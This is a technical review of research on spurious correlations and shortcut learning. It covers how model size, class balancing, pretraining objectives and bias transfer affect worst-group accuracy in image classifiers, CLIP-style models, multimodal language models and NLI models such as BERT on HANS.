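A small model cannot memorise many individual images. If it classifies by the background, it gets both minority groups wrong, and reweighting gives these groups half of the weight in the loss, so the model reaches a lower loss by classifying by the bird.

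A large model can get every training image right whichever cue it uses, so weighting the examples no longer favours the bird as a cue. When the training classes can be separated perfectly, unregularised logistic regression approaches the classifier with the largest margin, however the examples are weighted. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, describe the same two extremes for imbalanced classes, where weighting the loss is optimal for models with few parameters and ineffective for those that separate the data.

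The outcome then depends on which perfect solution the training procedure prefers. Sagawa and colleagues propose that it prefers the one that memorises the fewest examples. Their simulation has 3,000 training examples, and the cue agrees with the label in 2,700 of them. Each example contains 100 noisy measurements of the core feature and 100 cleaner measurements of the cue. The average of the core measurements is centred on +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so it has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. The average of the cue measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1 and almost never has the wrong sign. This gives two very different amounts of memorisation:

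- A model that uses only the cue has to memorise the 300 examples where the cue misleads.
- A model that uses only the core feature has to memorise about 476 examples where noise gives the wrong answer.

A network that relies on the cue has to memorise fewer examples than one that relies on the core feature. If the cue agreed with the label only half the time, a network using it would have to memorise 1,500 examples, more than it would with the core feature.

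More generally, let $p$ be the majority fraction, meaning the share of examples where the cue agrees with the label. Let $e_{\text{cue}}$ and $e_{\text{core}}$ be the rates at which noise makes a model misread each feature. The cue requires less memorisation when

$$p\,e_{\text{cue}} + (1-p)(1-e_{\text{cue}}) < e_{\text{core}} .$$

With the simulation's core feature and a cue that is never misread, the majority fraction has to exceed 84%. If the majority fraction is 90%, the cue's noise variance has to be less than about half the core feature's. These thresholds are approximate because a real model can combine both features. In the simulations, large models did worse than small ones only when the cue was no noisier than the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better than every small one.

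The researchers also checked that the cue was responsible by replacing it with noise. With the cue present, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. With noise instead of the cue, a large model did best.

They proved a version of the argument for a linear classifier with one core feature, one cue and many noise features that it can use to memorise individual examples. Training prefers the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising an example requires extra weight. If $n$ is the number of training examples and $n_{\min}$ the number in the minority groups, then

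$$\|w_{\text{cue}}\|^2 \le a + b\,n_{\min}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c\,n ,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ do not depend on the number of examples. When the minority is small enough, the solution that uses the cue has smaller weights.

The theorem guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds only when the majority fraction is at least 99.95% and there are at least 100 minority examples, which together imply at least 200,000 majority examples. The core feature's noise variance must also be at least about 270 times the cue's. Waterbirds has a majority fraction of 95%, far below what the theorem requires, so the simulations are better evidence for datasets like it.

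On Waterbirds, a model that uses the background still has to memorise 240 images. Using the bird requires less memorisation only if the available features misidentify fewer than 5% of the birds. Better features could therefore change which cue a large model uses, even with the same training images. The account also assumes that models favour the spurious feature because the core feature is noisier. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the reason could instead be that the core feature is more complex, which would be a case of simplicity bias.

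### Discarding data and limiting the fit

If memorisation is the problem, removing majority examples should help, because it makes the cue less useful. Sagawa and colleagues randomly cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 224 images from Waterbirds and 5,548 from CelebA. Larger models then did better on average and on the worst group. On CelebA, a large model trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with reweighting. Both had average errors of about 11%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2023) gives a geometric explanation, in which imbalance skews the maximum-margin classifier and equal group sizes restore the symmetry.

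Strong regularisation, in the form of a large penalty on the weights, also helped. It kept big models from fitting every image and substantially lowered their worst-group error under reweighting. With this penalty, a large model did best on Waterbirds among the sizes tested, but a small one still did best on CelebA. The number of weights therefore matters less than whether the model fits all the exceptions.

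### Damage in the final classifier

A network that memorises exceptions may still have learned useful features. In the Waterbirds experiment, the feature extractor never changed, so the extra errors must have come from the classifier on top. In the CelebA experiment, the whole network grew, so the errors could have come from either the feature extractor or the classifier.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, found that in some settings the bias is limited to the classification layer. In the networks they examined, the internal features of different groups formed reasonably distinct clusters, and the scores of rare groups were shifted in a consistent direction. They tested two repairs that leave the feature extractor unchanged:

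- Retrain only the last layer, for example on data with fewer majority examples.
- Use a different decision threshold for each value of the cue. If a land background lowers every image's "waterbird" score by 3, lowering the threshold by 3 for images on land cancels the shift. This requires knowing the background of each new image.

Both repairs were competitive with methods that change the original training. After correction, larger models could have a lower worst-group error than smaller ones. Networks of different sizes can therefore rank differently before and after correction, and the ranking after correction is more useful to someone who plans to repair the final layer.

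### Larger pretrained networks under standard training

Reweighting is impossible without group labels, so Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied standard training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of ResNet, VGG and MobileNet for images and BERT for text, and trained the networks until they fitted all or nearly all of the training data. They used Waterbirds, MultiNLI, the usual CelebA task and a second CelebA task in which the label is lipstick and the cue is earrings.

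| Starting weights | Waterbirds | Both CelebA tasks | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Larger networks do better | Little change | Larger networks do better |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18's. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable.

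This is compatible with the results with reweighting. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds without reweighting, worst-group error fell as the classifier grew and then stayed around 50%. Larger networks trained from scratch did no worse than smaller ones, but this is weak evidence that increasing size is harmless. In Ghosal and Li's tests on Waterbirds, networks trained from scratch already got almost the whole worst group wrong, so a larger one could hardly do worse.

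The two Waterbirds experiments also enlarged different parts of the model. One added random features on top of a fixed ResNet-18, which makes it easier to memorise images but adds no new information about birds. The other replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-152, which changes the features themselves. If the larger network recognises birds more reliably, a classifier that uses the bird has fewer images to memorise, while one that uses the background still has to memorise 240. This would explain why larger size helped pretrained networks but not those trained from scratch, although Pham and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

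Earlier results from Ghosal and colleagues fit the same pattern. Worst-group accuracy rose steadily with size among the ViTs pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, but not among the DeiT models pretrained on the smaller one.

Some of these gains may again come from recognising birds better rather than from relying less on the background. Increasing network size was also a poor substitute for using group labels. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds for standard training, compared with 84.6% in earlier work for group DRO, which uses group labels.

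### How class balancing changes the effect of size

Waterbirds on land are rare for two reasons: the background is unusual, and waterbirds are the smaller class. A network can therefore fail on them just by favouring the answer "landbird". To separate the two effects, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, balanced the classes before comparing sizes. This requires the ordinary labels but not the group labels. They compared several ways of doing it:

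- Subsetting randomly discards examples from the larger class until the classes are equal.
- Upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class, which on average has the same effect as upsampling.
- Mixture balancing, their own method, discards some of the larger class and upsamples the smaller class to make up the remaining difference.

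The best way to balance the classes depends on whether the rare groups are in the larger class, which subsetting shrinks to match the smaller one. In Waterbirds, subsetting cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 and leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. In CelebA, it keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Subsetting accordingly lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA.

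Upsampling and upweighting failed in a different way, with worst-group accuracy collapsing during long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the small group of examples they saw repeatedly, and report that well-timed early stopping seems to limit the drop.

They then fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 models with 3.4 to 88 million weights on the image datasets and BERT models with 4.4 to 109 million on the text datasets, training each to completion with three seeds. With suitable balancing, increasing model size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all the training data, and by up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, larger models did about the same as smaller ones or worse, with the largest declines on CivilComments.

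*Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis by one of the same researchers, reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with mixture balancing rose from 69.2% for the smallest ConvNeXt-V2 to 81.1% for the largest. Larger models trained on unbalanced data could lose more than 10%.

LaBonte and colleagues report that larger BERT models had much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, whose classes are balanced from the start and which BERT never fitted completely. But a BERT with 4 million weights is also much worse at the task itself, so part of the 40-point gain probably comes from larger models being better at the task overall rather than relying less on negation words.

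Balancing also changed the results for the ResNets that Pham and colleagues studied. On Waterbirds, increasing network size helped much more after balancing, whether the researchers trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size. ConvNeXt-V2 did improve with size on CelebA, so the effect of size varies by architecture.

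Balancing the classes by subsetting leaves the spurious correlation largely intact, since about 95% of the birds in each class still have the matching background. The better trend on Waterbirds therefore suggests that class imbalance had hidden some of the benefit of a larger network.

Class imbalance can't explain the original harm. LaBonte and colleagues attribute that result to standard training on imbalanced classes, but Sagawa and colleagues obtained it with group reweighting, which balances the classes as well as the groups. The results of both studies suggest that giving rare examples more weight can fail once a network is able to memorise them. Discarding majority examples avoids this problem, provided it does not also remove a rare group.

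### Vision-language models that differ only in size

A network can memorise exceptions during fine-tuning, but a vision-language model such as CLIP can classify images without being trained on the task. It matches each image to a description such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair". Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 of these models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights, in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*.

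Besides ImageNet and CelebA, the researchers used UrbanCars, an artificial dataset of city and country cars whose two spurious cues are the background and an additional object, such as a traffic light or a cow. They also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in ViT size, with the same model family, training data, image resolution and patch size.

| Measure | Rank correlation with size, all models | Average change with a larger ViT, matched models | Comparisons in which the larger ViT did better |
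|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | +2.6 points | 25 of 26 |
| CelebA worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | −0.6 points | at most 10 of 26 |
| UrbanCars worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | −4.2 points | 12 of 26 |

The CelebA row shows why matching is necessary. Across all the models, larger ones tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, but they had no advantage when the models differed only in size. Larger models are often also trained on better data, which could explain the correlation.

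The average loss on UrbanCars is also weak evidence that increasing size reliably does harm. Larger models did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and the changes varied widely, which suggests that size has no consistent effect. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.0% and 83.1%, had worst-group accuracies of 31.2% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

Sarridis and colleagues conclude that size matters less as the number of spurious cues grows. Their benchmarks can't establish this, because UrbanCars and CelebA differ in more than the number of cues. UrbanCars uses images pasted together and a different task, and its prompts use car types such as "sedan" and "pickup" to stand for city and country cars. A test of their explanation would add a second cue to the same images and leave the task and prompts unchanged.

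### When size helps and when it harms

The results are largely compatible once the training conditions are taken into account:

| What grows | Training | Effect of size on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| A small CNN trained from scratch, or a classifier on fixed features | Group reweighting, until the model fits every example | Harmful |
| The same models | Standard training | Little effect, with poor results at every size |
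| The same models | Equal-sized groups, after discarding data | Helpful |
| A whole pretrained network | Standard training | Helpful or neutral on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI in the tests by Pham and colleagues; harmful on CivilComments in those by LaBonte and colleagues |
| A whole pretrained network | Suitable class balancing | Usually helpful |
| A vision-language model | No training on the task | No consistent effect |

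Someone choosing between two sizes of a pretrained network can start by balancing the classes and fine-tuning both. No balancing method is best in every case, but choosing a method may not require group labels. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues would have chosen the same method whether they used worst-class or worst-group accuracy.

If some of the data has group labels, it helps to measure worst-group accuracy on both training and test images. A network that classifies every waterbird on land correctly in training but misclassifies many in the test set has probably memorised the exceptions. In that case, early stopping, stronger regularisation or training a new final layer is worth trying before switching to a smaller network.

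## What pretraining changes

Pretraining affects which cue a network uses because it sets how strong each feature is when training on the target task begins. In the earlier linear-model calculation, a cue with three times the amplitude of the core feature contributed nine times as much to the score after one training step. Suppose pretraining makes the core feature six times as strong and leaves the cue unchanged. The core feature now has twice the cue's amplitude and contributes four times as much. If pretraining strengthened the cue instead, the cue's original advantage would grow. Both effects occur in practice, sometimes in the same network.

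### Telling the object from its surroundings

Pretraining helps vision transformers (ViTs) distinguish objects from their backgrounds. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained a linear classifier to label each image patch as foreground or background using the frozen features of 25 pretrained ViTs. The classifier succeeded with all 25 but did much worse with randomly initialised versions of the same networks, so the architecture alone doesn't account for this ability. For several networks, accuracy did not fall when the researchers replaced all the textures in an image with random ones.

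The networks had four kinds of pretraining: supervised object recognition, matching images to text as in CLIP, masked-image modelling (reconstructing hidden patches), and self-distillation, in which a network learns without labels to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. Masked-image models tended to do best and object-recognition models worst. DeiT-III did much better than the other object-recognition models, so the training recipe probably matters too.

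These results concern what can be decoded from a network, and a network that separates the bird from the water can still classify by the water. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the two networks that learned partly by reconstructing hidden parts of images ranked far apart on Waterbirds, one near the top and the other near the bottom.

### Four objectives on the same architecture

Comparing networks that share an architecture helps show whether the training objective affects which cue they use. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) compared four ResNet-50s in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. One had ordinary supervised training and one was CLIP's. The other two, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learned without labels from differently cropped and recoloured copies of each image.

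The researchers fitted linear classifiers to the features to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. Then they made two cues uninformative. They put a logo on every truck picture, because logos often appear on photographs of garbage trucks. For the fish, they kept only pictures that include people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent from the preprint of the paper, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

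| Pretraining | Trucks, original | Trucks, all with logo | Fish, original | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP lost the most accuracy on trucks, while Barlow Twins and SimCLR lost the most on fish. Architecture can't explain this difference because all three models share the same one. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute it to the pretraining objectives. Text in a picture helps CLIP find the matching caption, while a person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops, which helps Barlow Twins and SimCLR match two crops of the same image.

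The supervised network lost at most 2 points, but it had presumably trained on labels for these classes. CLIP also learned from different images than the others, so its sensitivity to logos may come partly from its data.

### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, $p(y\mid x)$, and a shortcut may be enough for that. A generative classifier learns the probability of the image given the label, $p(x\mid y)$, and chooses

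$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\; p_\theta(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

It has to model the bird as well as the water, since both are in the picture.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built image classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a photograph, they added random noise to it 100 times, had the model estimate the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. For text, they used a small language model that reads a label and then predicts the words of a comment. They trained both these models and the ordinary classifiers used for comparison from scratch.

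The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, where it gives accuracy on images from a new hospital.

| Dataset | Standard training | Class-balanced training | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 31.6 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 26.1 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

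The generative classifier did best on all five, but on CelebA, balancing the classes brings an ordinary classifier within half a point of it.

The 47-point gain on Waterbirds has more than one source. The diffusion model has 395 million weights and a ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better. The diffusion model also works on images compressed by a network that was pretrained on other data. When a simple compression method fitted only to Waterbirds replaced that network, worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%. That is still nearly twice the ordinary classifier's score, so the pretrained compressor accounts for only part of the gain.

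The closest test of the objective itself uses a single transformer design of fixed size on CivilComments:

| Training objective | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the comment | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Predict the comment's words, then the label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Predict the comment's words, given the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The pretraining objective changed worst-group accuracy by 26 points, more than most of the differences between CNNs and transformers of similar size. Learning to predict the words helped only when the model already had the label.

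Some of the gain may come from a shift in the decision threshold. The generative text classifier picks the label under which the comment is most probable, which treats toxic and harmless comments as equally common. Because toxic comments are a minority, the classifier labels more comments as toxic than it otherwise would. That would improve accuracy on groups of toxic comments and lower average accuracy, which did fall by nearly 12 points.

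Li and colleagues also measured how strongly each example influenced training. In the ordinary classifier, the influence of the majority examples soon fell almost to zero, as gradient starvation predicts. In the generative classifier, the majority examples continued to have about as much influence as the minority examples.

Generative classifiers don't always favour the core feature. In a simulation, a linear generative classifier gave almost no weight to the spurious cue after only 16 examples. But when Li and colleagues made the core feature four times as noisy, the classifier did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the minority. The method favours features that vary little within a class, and in some datasets these may be spurious. It also takes a lot of compute, since a two-class problem requires 200 passes through the network per image.

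On Waterbirds, the generative classifier scores higher than the pretrained ResNet-50 of Izmailov and colleagues (68.9%) but lower than their pretrained ConvNeXt (88.9%). A better training objective can therefore make up for some missing pretraining, though not necessarily for the best pretraining available.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

A pretrained network can bring along a cue that never appears in the target data. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a linear classifier. For an example with input $x$ and label $y$ (0 or 1), one step of training changes the weights by

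$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\big(\sigma(w^\top x)-y\big)\,x ,$$

where $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. The change is a multiple of $x$. If the cue is absent from every target image, its entry in $x$ is always zero and its weight never changes. A classifier that starts with a weight of 2 on the cue still has a weight of 2 after any amount of fine-tuning. Tests on the target data can't reveal this, because the cue is missing from them too.

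The researchers then planted a cue in a real network by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, pretraining a ResNet-18 on the result and adapting it to other datasets. Adding the square to test images caused more errors in this network than in one pretrained on unaltered images. The effect appeared even when only a small share of the pretraining images had the square, and a larger share did not consistently strengthen it after adaptation.

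Whether the bias could be removed depended on both the target data and the method of adaptation:

| Target data | Only the last layer retrained | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | Bias remains | Bias remains, but weaker |
| Squares added at random in every class | Bias remains in part | Bias disappears |

Networks also stayed sensitive to natural cues after fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared only with dogs. After fine-tuning on photographs without any people, the network was still highly sensitive to whether people were present. In another experiment, a network that had learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones kept this bias after the researchers retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

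These two biases were strengthened on purpose, but ordinary ImageNet pretraining also leaves biases in a network. A yellow disc is evidence for ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, and CIFAR-10 has no such class. Pasting a yellow disc onto CIFAR-10 images changed the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet, but not those of networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

### Cues in CLIP and models built on it

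When CLIP classifies images without training on the task, the cues it uses must come from pretraining. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on the Waterbirds dataset, CLIP recognises 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land.

Models built on CLIP can inherit its cues. PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues fitted a classifier to its features to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two collections. They found that PubMedCLIP gave two COVID-19 scans similar features mainly because both had text printed on them. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, attributes the text reading to CLIP in its summary, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*.

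The classifier was 88.6% accurate over the whole test set, but it raised false alarms on 40% of the healthy scans from the more varied of the two collections, though that is only 10 of 25 scans. The target data could also have caused these errors, since every COVID-19 scan came from that collection and most of the healthy ones came from the other. Pretraining made the printed text easy for the classifier to use, and the way the researchers combined the collections probably made that text predictive of the diagnosis.

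*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports a similar interaction for traces of how an image was taken or processed. Their effect on predictions depends on how strongly they correlate with the labels.

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of 13,100 ordinary photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with each kind shown on an easy and a hard background. One CLIP model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% on grass. The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models that share one architecture, ViT-B/16, but were pretrained on different datasets. The first five rows are CLIP models.

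| Pretraining data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| OpenAI's own collection | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| DataComp, 1 billion pairs, filtered for quality | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| DFN, 2 billion pairs, filtered for quality | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| ImageNet with labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |

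Training on five times as much LAION data made almost no difference, but training on the filtered datasets gave higher accuracy and smaller drops. Larger models also had smaller drops. When trained on the 2 billion LAION pairs, ViT-B/16 dropped 20.0 points and the largest ViT dropped 10.6.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, even after adjusting for accuracy on the easy backgrounds, but the error rates give reason for caution. The largest model made fewer errors than ViT-B/16 on both easy backgrounds (12.4% against 26.8%) and hard ones (23.0% against 46.8%). However, hard backgrounds multiplied the error rate by about as much in both models, by 1.85 in the largest and 1.75 in ViT-B/16.

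Networks trained on ImageNet labels were also less affected by the background than CLIP, partly because the dataset includes only animals for which the background changed one CLIP model's accuracy by more than 5 points. The fairest comparison is between two ViT-B/16s, one trained with CLIP and one on ImageNet labels, which both score 85.0% on easy backgrounds. On hard backgrounds, the one trained on ImageNet labels scores 4.4 points higher.

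Backgrounds may not account for the whole drop. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors instead to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar animals. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), isolating the animal from its background left the gap almost unchanged for some CLIP models, at about 10 points for one and 6 for another.

CLIP's robustness also depends on how its user builds the classifier. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), CLIP lost much of its advantage on images without the usual spurious cues after the researchers trained a linear layer on its features using ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers are, but much worse at handling text in images and ambiguous class names such as "crane". Replacing CLIP's text prompts with a trained layer may therefore reduce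 these errors but make the classifier less robust to spurious correlations.

### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models answer questions about images, and many use an image encoder like CLIP's. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 natural spurious correlations from questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly. In one type of example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

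All 15 models tested scored between 15% and 38% on the original images, below the 41% expected from guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 29%, compared with 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. These scores are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in normal use, because the test uses questions that had already misled a strong model. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its score from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on artificial examples of some spurious correlations raised its accuracy on others from 35% to 78%, but its general performance fell by 14 points.

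More recent models still make this kind of error. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. The kind of animal is a spurious cue for the count, since it gives the right answer for nearly every real photograph. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

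| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 62.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | – | 64.6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the other commercial model tested, also did worse on the altered pictures than the best open models. In 77% of all errors on these pictures, the wrong answer was the object's normal count. Poor counting would have produced a wider spread of wrong answers.

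Larger models did better in most families, but in Gemma-3 accuracy fell with size. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal pictures but a below-average score on altered ones, so a leaderboard based only on normal pictures would rank it first despite this weakness. The main tests had reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four of the open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. Telling models that some pictures were altered raised accuracy on those pictures by 4.3 points.

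The form of a question can exaggerate the problem. In an earlier test from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models got every question about normal pictures right but only 25% of those about altered ones. The questions were of the form "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", so the right answer was always "yes" for normal pictures and "no" for altered ones. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions because these models tend to say "yes". But that tendency can't explain why removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points when the models had to count.

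### When pretraining already covers the benchmark

A pretrained network can do well on a benchmark because its pretraining data contained the benchmark's classes. Izmailov and colleagues noted that the larger ImageNet includes labels for many of the birds in Waterbirds, so the network only has to learn during fine-tuning how to sort known species into waterbirds and landbirds.

Pretraining on labeled birds helps a network reach high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but this does not reliably predict its performance on tasks whose core feature was not labeled in pretraining. For example, a network that has learned to distinguish gulls from warblers has had no comparable training in recognizing collapsed lungs, and may rely on the presence of a chest tube instead.

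It is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from overlap. In Ghosal and Li's results, DeiT-III-Small and BiT R50x1 each gained 11 to 12 points on Waterbirds when pretrained on the larger ImageNet, but the larger ImageNet also has about ten times as many images as the smaller one. A direct test would replace the bird images in the larger ImageNet with an equal number of other images and pretrain again. If most of the gain disappeared, that would show it came from the bird images.

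Pretraining images can also overlap with test images. Wang and colleagues point to evidence that CLIP's training data contain earlier robustness benchmarks, which makes its scores on those benchmarks hard to interpret.

### What to ask before adopting a pretrained model

- Did the pretraining data include the classes or images of the benchmark that recommends the model? If so, test it on a task whose classes were not in the data.
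- Did the pretraining objective reward a cue that is present in the target images? For a model trained on captions, printed text is the first thing to check.
- Does the model respond to the cue when someone adds it to images that lack it? Ordinary test images can't reveal a cue that they don't contain.
- Will it be possible to fine-tune the whole network on images where the cue appears in every class? In the experiments with the yellow square, this was the only combination that removed the bias.
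- How often will the cue be misleading in use?

The last question can change which model is best. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, predict a model's error on a new task as

$$\text{predicted error}=\text{source error}+\sum_j R_j\,d_j ,$$

where the source error comes from a set of labelled questions, $R_j$ is the extra error when cue $j$ misleads, and $d_j$ is the share of questions in the new task on which it does. They measure $R_j$ by editing 100 images so that the cue suggests the wrong answer, then subtracting the error under a similar edit that doesn't mislead.

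Suppose model A has a source error of 5% and a background reliance of 40 points, while model B has a source error of 10% and a background reliance of 10 points. Model A has the lower predicted error as long as the background is misleading on fewer than one question in six. If it is misleading on half of them, A's predicted error is 25% and B's is 15%.

Reliance on one cue also did not reliably predict reliance on another. Across 18 open multimodal models, the rank correlation between reliance on misleading text and reliance on scene context was −0.34, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A model that ignores misleading text may therefore still infer objects from the scene, so each cue needs to be tested separately.

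In tests on new images where most questions were misleading, choosing models by predicted error instead of source error lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two image collections. The researchers predicted a similar improvement on a third collection, COCO, but did not find one. The method doesn't require running every candidate model on the new task, but it needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples to calibrate the detector that estimates how often the cue misleads. The tests covered only yes/no questions about whether an object is present.

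## Shortcuts in language models

Much of the research on spurious cues in text concerns natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label in the training data is usually "entailment". A model can therefore do well by checking for shared words and ignoring sentence structure.

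### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied the shortcut of assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. They counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI that support this shortcut and 261 that contradict it. They then built HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs in which all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise but only half of the pairs are entailments. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor".

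The pairs cover three forms of the shortcut. In the first, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, as in the example above. In the second, it repeats consecutive words from the premise ("The doctor near the actor danced" paired with "The actor danced"). In the third, it repeats a complete clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" paired with "The artist slept").

The researchers trained four models on MultiNLI. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The three middle columns cover only pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and guessing would score 50% on those pairs.

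| Model | MultiNLI | Rearranged words | Run of words | Whole clause | Rearranged words, after training on similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 26 |
| ESIM (recurrent) | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| SPINN (tree-structured) | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 90 |
| BERT (pretrained transformer) | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 100 |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, so it was right on 95% to 99% of the pairs that are entailments. Crowdworkers scored 75% on the entailments and 77% on the other pairs, so the difficulty of the sentences alone does not explain the models' imbalance.

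The last column shows which failures come from a model's design and which come from its training data. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training set, and BERT and ESIM then got every rearranged pair right. Only DA still failed badly, because it ignores word order and so can't distinguish who paid from who was paid. SPINN's small lead over ESIM on runs and clauses may come from its tree structure, but SPINN also receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence. BERT's lead may come from pretraining rather than attention.

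BERT encoded the core feature, who did what to whom, but did not use it when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object. It scored 0% on these examples, although other researchers have recovered that information from its internal representations with over 90% accuracy.

The added pairs can create a new shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers left out pairs in which a passive premise entails the hypothesis but kept those in which it does not. BERT then got 0% of the omitted kind right, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment".

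### Recurrent and tree-structured networks

To isolate the effect of architecture, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" becomes "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Every question in the training set fit both rules.

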